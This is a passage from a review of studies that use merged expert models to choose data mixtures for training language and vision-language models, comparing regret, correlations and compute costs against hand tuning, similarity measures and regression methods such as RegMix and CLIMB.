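| InternVL3.5-2B, three | 66.0 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 66.4 |
| InternVL3.5-2B, four | 65.5 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
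| InternVL3.5-2B, four, full fine-tuning | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.0 | 66.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, four | 72.7 | 72.7 | 72.8 | 73.0 |

With LoRA, the regret was never more than 0.4 points. The selected mixtures beat equal shares, which require no search, by about 0.3 points on average across the ten settings, but equal shares did better in two of them. With the larger models, the regret was 0 and 0.2 points, so there is no sign that the method gets worse between 2 and 8 billion parameters.

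With full fine-tuning, the regret rose to about 1 point, and the selected mixture achieved only about a third of the possible gain over the median. Berasi and colleagues reused their LoRA settings for these runs, and they suggest that the learning rate may have been too high for full fine-tuning, which would have pushed the experts further apart. They did not test lower rates, so the larger regret could also come from full fine-tuning itself.

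The choice of mixture matters more to a developer who wants one particular skill. With four domains, using merged models to select a separate mixture for each benchmark left an average regret of 1.4 points for Qwen2-VL-2B and 0.7 for InternVL3.5-2B, compared with 1.7 and 1.8 for equal shares. Merging therefore clearly helped InternVL3.5-2B and slightly helped Qwen2-VL-2B.

Results varied widely on OK-VQA, a benchmark of questions about images that require outside knowledge. With two domains, the mixture that merging selected for Qwen2-VL-2B scored 37.8, compared with 40.7 for equal shares and 41.6 for the best candidate. For InternVL3.5-2B, the selected mixture scored 28.2, compared with 32.5 for equal shares. With four domains, merging found the best mixture for InternVL3.5-2B, which scored 32.2, compared with 25.2 for equal shares. The best mixtures for OK-VQA contained a lot of text-reading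 and perception data, although the benchmark appears to test general knowledge. Merging often pointed to such mixtures too, so it can find useful combinations that a developer might not think of.

### Results from mid-training

Wang and colleagues evaluated 40 merged models, fitted a regression model to their scores to predict how other mixtures would score, and trained a model for 200 billion tokens on the mixture with the best predicted score. They compared it with a mixture that their data team had tuned by hand over ten rounds of training. The selected mixture averaged 58.4 and the manual one 57.9. The selected mixture scored 1.1 points higher on both mathematics and code, and the two were within 0.2 points of each other on knowledge, language and reasoning. Sampling each domain in proportion to its size, with no tuning, averaged 54.2.

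In this experiment, MergeMix set only the shares of the four domains. The data team still set the proportions within each domain, such as the split between contest problems and repositories in the code data. A further experiment separated the two choices.

| Shares of the domains | Shares within each domain | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Manual | 57.9 |
| MergeMix | Uniform | 57.6 |
| MergeMix | Manual | 58.4 |
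| MergeMix | MergeMix | 58.2 |

Without manual tuning inside the domains, the selected shares did slightly worse than the fully manual mixture, while the fully automatic version did 0.3 points better. If scores vary by a few tenths of a point between runs, these experiments show that merging can match expert tuning, but not that it does better.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the search halfway through training and obtained nearly the same mixture. Switching to it made a negligible difference, so one search at the start seems to be enough for a run of this length.

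Li and colleagues judged each mixture by ranking its final model against the 96 reference models on general, code and mathematics benchmarks, then averaging the three ranks. Their best mixture, found with 224 merged models, had an average rank of 24, compared with 36.7 for a mixture that kept the datasets' natural proportions.

The search was not very stable, however. With 56 merged models it gave 41% of the mixture to one mathematics dataset, but with 224 it gave that dataset 0.2%, and the resulting mathematics score fell from 19.3 to 15.8. With 448 the score fell to 12.0 and the average rank worsened to 27.7. Li and colleagues suggest that too many merged models may lead the search to fit noise. It's also possible that the regression model predicts almost equal performance for many different mixtures, so small changes in the data produce very different choices.

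Average rank can also exaggerate small differences. A hand-designed mixture placed 94th on general benchmarks with a score of 58.1, while another method's mixture placed second with 59.2. This difference of 1.1 points covered 92 places, so it counted as much in the average as a 92-place difference in mathematics, where scores vary much more.

*Merge to Mix*, MergeMix and DeMix all use merging to choose a training mixture, whereas *OptiMer* (2026) searches for merge weights in order to use the merged model itself. It compares this model with models trained on data ratios derived from the best merge weights, and concludes that merging is better than data mixing for continued pre-training. *OptiMer* used DARE, which randomly drops some weight changes, and let each coefficient vary separately between 0 and 1, so the result is not about plain weighted averaging. The search was also noisy, because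 it scored each of 100 candidates on only 100 questions per task before retesting the top three on 300. At an accuracy of 50%, a score from 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points.

### Comparison with similarity and regression

Choosing datasets that resemble the target task takes less compute. Tao and colleagues tested this by comparing the base model's internal representations of training and target examples, using six measures of similarity. Cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.19 with joint accuracy on images and 0.17 on language. Distance was also a weak predictor, with correlations of −0.29 and −0.14 (a good distance measure would be close to −1). The correlations for merging were 0.78 and 0.57.

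Training on the datasets chosen by the best of the six similarity measures gave 0.483 on images and 0.394 on language. The language score is no better than that of random choice, even though picking the best measure after seeing the results gives the similarity measures an advantage. Merged models have the advantage of being tested on the target task itself, which can reveal when apparently similar data does harm.

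Regression is a stronger competitor to merging. A developer trains on a few mixtures, fits a curve that relates each domain's share to performance, and uses it to predict how the remaining mixtures will perform. Berasi and colleagues repeatedly held out 8 of 24 mixtures and fitted regressions to between 2 and 16 of the others. For Qwen2-VL-2B, regression needed 15 or 16 training runs to rank the held-out mixtures as well as merging did with three or four experts. For InternVL3.5-2B, regression eventually matched merging when there were four domains, but not when there were three. Berasi and colleagues call these results inconclusive because there were few mixtures.

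Li and colleagues compared merging with shorter joint runs, whose results are used to fit two regression methods, RegMix and CLIMB. The table shows the rank correlation with the 96 reference models when the data are divided into 7 or 15 datasets. Budgets are in billions of training tokens and count testing the merged models as an equivalent number of tokens.

| Method | 7 datasets: budget | 7 datasets: correlation | 15 datasets: budget | 15 datasets: correlation |
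|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 joint runs, 2 billion tokens each | 224 | 0.53 | 224 | 0.66 |
| 112 joint runs, 4 billion tokens each | 448 | 0.51 | 448 | 0.81 |
| 112 joint runs, 12 billion tokens each | 1,344 | 0.82 | 1,344 | 0.84 |
| Merging, 10 billion tokens per expert | 71 | 0.60 | 151 | 0.80 |
| Merging, 30 billion tokens per expert | 211 | 0.81 | 451 | 0.83 |

With 7 datasets, merging matched the joint runs that used the most tokens, with about a sixth as many. With 15 datasets, the advantage was smaller. Merging reached 0.80 with 151 billion tokens, about a third of what joint runs needed to reach 0.81, and at 450 billion tokens the two methods were almost equal. Merging requires one expert per dataset, so it needs more tokens as the number of datasets grows, while the developer can choose the number of joint runs freely.

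The final mixtures show a similar advantage for merging. At a budget of about 224 billion tokens, the best average rank was 35 for RegMix and 30 for CLIMB, compared with 24 for merging. Doubling the budget improved RegMix to 28 and CLIMB to 27.7. These results come from individual final models, and merging's average rank varied between 24 and 29.3 depending on how many merged models were tested.

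Regression also did well in the MergeMix experiments. Wang and colleagues fitted a version of RegMix to the ten manual runs, and its mixture averaged 58.1, only 0.3 points below the one selected by merging. Merging used much less compute, although most of the hundredfold saving comes from shorter runs. The paper's table estimates compute by multiplying model size, tokens and number of runs. By this measure, CLIMB needs 9.8 times as much compute as MergeMix, and scaling laws, which predict performance from smaller runs, need 7.5 times as much. The figures for these two methods come from their original papers, so the table compares different models and training stages.

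Na and colleagues understate how much processor time their method saves. Training experts on all 128 groups of papers takes 640 hours and lets a developer evaluate all 231 pairs of scientific fields. They estimate that training a separate model on each pair would take 2,688 hours. But each of the 22 fields appears in 21 pairs, so these runs would use 21 × 128 = 2,688 billion tokens. At their rate of five hours per billion tokens, this would take 13,440 hours, or 21 times as long as training the experts.

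### Length of the expert runs

Shorter expert runs reduce the compute needed for the search, but results differ on how short they can be. In the DeMix experiments, experts trained on 30 billion tokens predicted the ranking of long joint runs much better than those trained on 2 billion. Training on 50 billion tokens gave no further improvement (a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.81 for 30 billion). Yet Wang and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.92 with experts trained on only 5 billion tokens, a fortieth of the 200 billion used in their main run.

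One likely reason is that their base model had already been trained on 2 trillion tokens, so even a short expert run could show how new data affected skills such as mathematics. Li and colleagues used a base model trained on about 50 billion tokens of general text, and its experts may have needed longer training to learn anything measurable about mathematics or code. The studies also differ in the number of mixtures and in how they combine scores, so this explanation remains untested.

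Berasi and colleagues found that experts trained on 50,000 examples predicted the ranking of 100,000-example joint runs well, but experts trained on 10,000 examples did not. The poor predictions probably came from the difference in training length rather than from merging itself. When they also trained the joint models on only 10,000 examples, merging selected a mixture that matched the best average score for both 2-billion-parameter models.

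General data in the expert runs also helped in the DeMix experiments. The average correlation was 0.79 when general text made up half of each expert's data, 0.67 when it made up a quarter, and 0.65 with none. Shared data presumably makes merging easier by keeping the experts closer together and preserving general abilities. However, using half general text restricts the search to mixtures with at least 50% general text, which may exclude the best mixture for a specialised model.

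Datasets of unequal size create a further difficulty. The scientific fields that Na and colleagues studied contain between 1 and 20 groups of papers. In a test with 14 pairs of fields, they compared three ways of merging:

- Training one expert per field, with longer runs for larger fields, and averaging the two experts gave a Pearson correlation of 0.790.
- Training one expert per group for the same time and averaging all the groups equally gave 0.848.
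- Averaging the groups within each field first, then averaging the two fields equally, gave 0.984.

When each pair instead combined a scientific field with a Wikipedia topic, averaging all the groups equally was best (0.989) and averaging by field was much worse (0.807). Na and colleagues repeated the smaller groups more often when training joint models on scientific papers, which may have brought the fields closer to equal shares. If so, the results would fit the general rule that merge weights should match the shares in the joint run. A developer with no joint models to check against could easily pick the wrong weighting.

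With suitable weights, merged models led to good choices of data. In one test, Na and colleagues looked for the best scientific field to add to Wikipedia articles on technology. Across nine outside collections of text, the field chosen using merged models had a median true rank of 2 out of 22 and never ranked below fifth.

### From small models to larger ones

Choosing a mixture with a small model and using it for a larger one saves even more compute, and three of the studies report encouraging results. Na and colleagues used merged 130-million-parameter models to predict the perplexity of joint models with 1.1 billion parameters. The correlation over 14 mixtures was 0.926, slightly higher than the 0.907 obtained with small joint models. It was weaker for pairs of the smallest fields, mostly in the humanities. It was also weaker for these pairs when the merged and joint models were both small,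 so the likely cause is the similarity between the fields rather than the difference in model size.

Wang and colleagues trained a 16-billion-parameter model on the mixture from their 8-billion-parameter model, and this mixture again beat the manual one. Li and colleagues reused their 1.7-billion-parameter mixtures for an 8-billion-parameter model, with average ranks of 27.7 to 31.3 for merging and 30 to 41.7 for RegMix and CLIMB. The mixture that ranked best for the small model did not rank best for the large one, which suggests that the differences between the mixtures selected by merging were partly noise.

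### Spread between candidates and random variation

Correlations from different studies are hard to compare because the candidate mixtures differed far more in performance in some studies than in others. In *Merge to Mix*, the best subset beat the average random one by 15 points on images and 12 on language. Its candidates included clearly unsuitable data, such as pictures of house numbers for a car recognition task. In the main LoRA runs by Berasi and colleagues, which used 100,000 examples each, the best mixture was at most 0.7 points better than the median. Their Spearman coefficients of up to 0.78 are fairly impressive for such similar candidates.

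When candidates are close together, random variation in joint training also limits the correlation. Let s be the standard deviation of the mixtures' true quality and e the standard deviation caused by the random seed. Even a perfect measure of true quality would then have a correlation with single joint runs of only

s / √(s² + e²).

If s and e are equal, this is 0.71. A correlation of 0.7 could mean that merging is a poor guide, or that it is nearly perfect and the joint scores are noisy. Repeating some joint runs with different seeds would show which is true, but none of the five studies reports doing this.

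Without repeated runs, the regret figures are uncertain too. If 20 mixtures were equally good and their scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the highest score would be about 0.6 points above the average. This is close to the 0.7 points that separated the best four-domain mixture from the median for Qwen2-VL-2B in the main LoRA runs. The differences between those mixtures cannot all be noise, since the merged scores predicted them with a correlation well above chance. But part of the best mixture's lead is probably luck, so the true regret from choosing another mixture may be smaller than reported.
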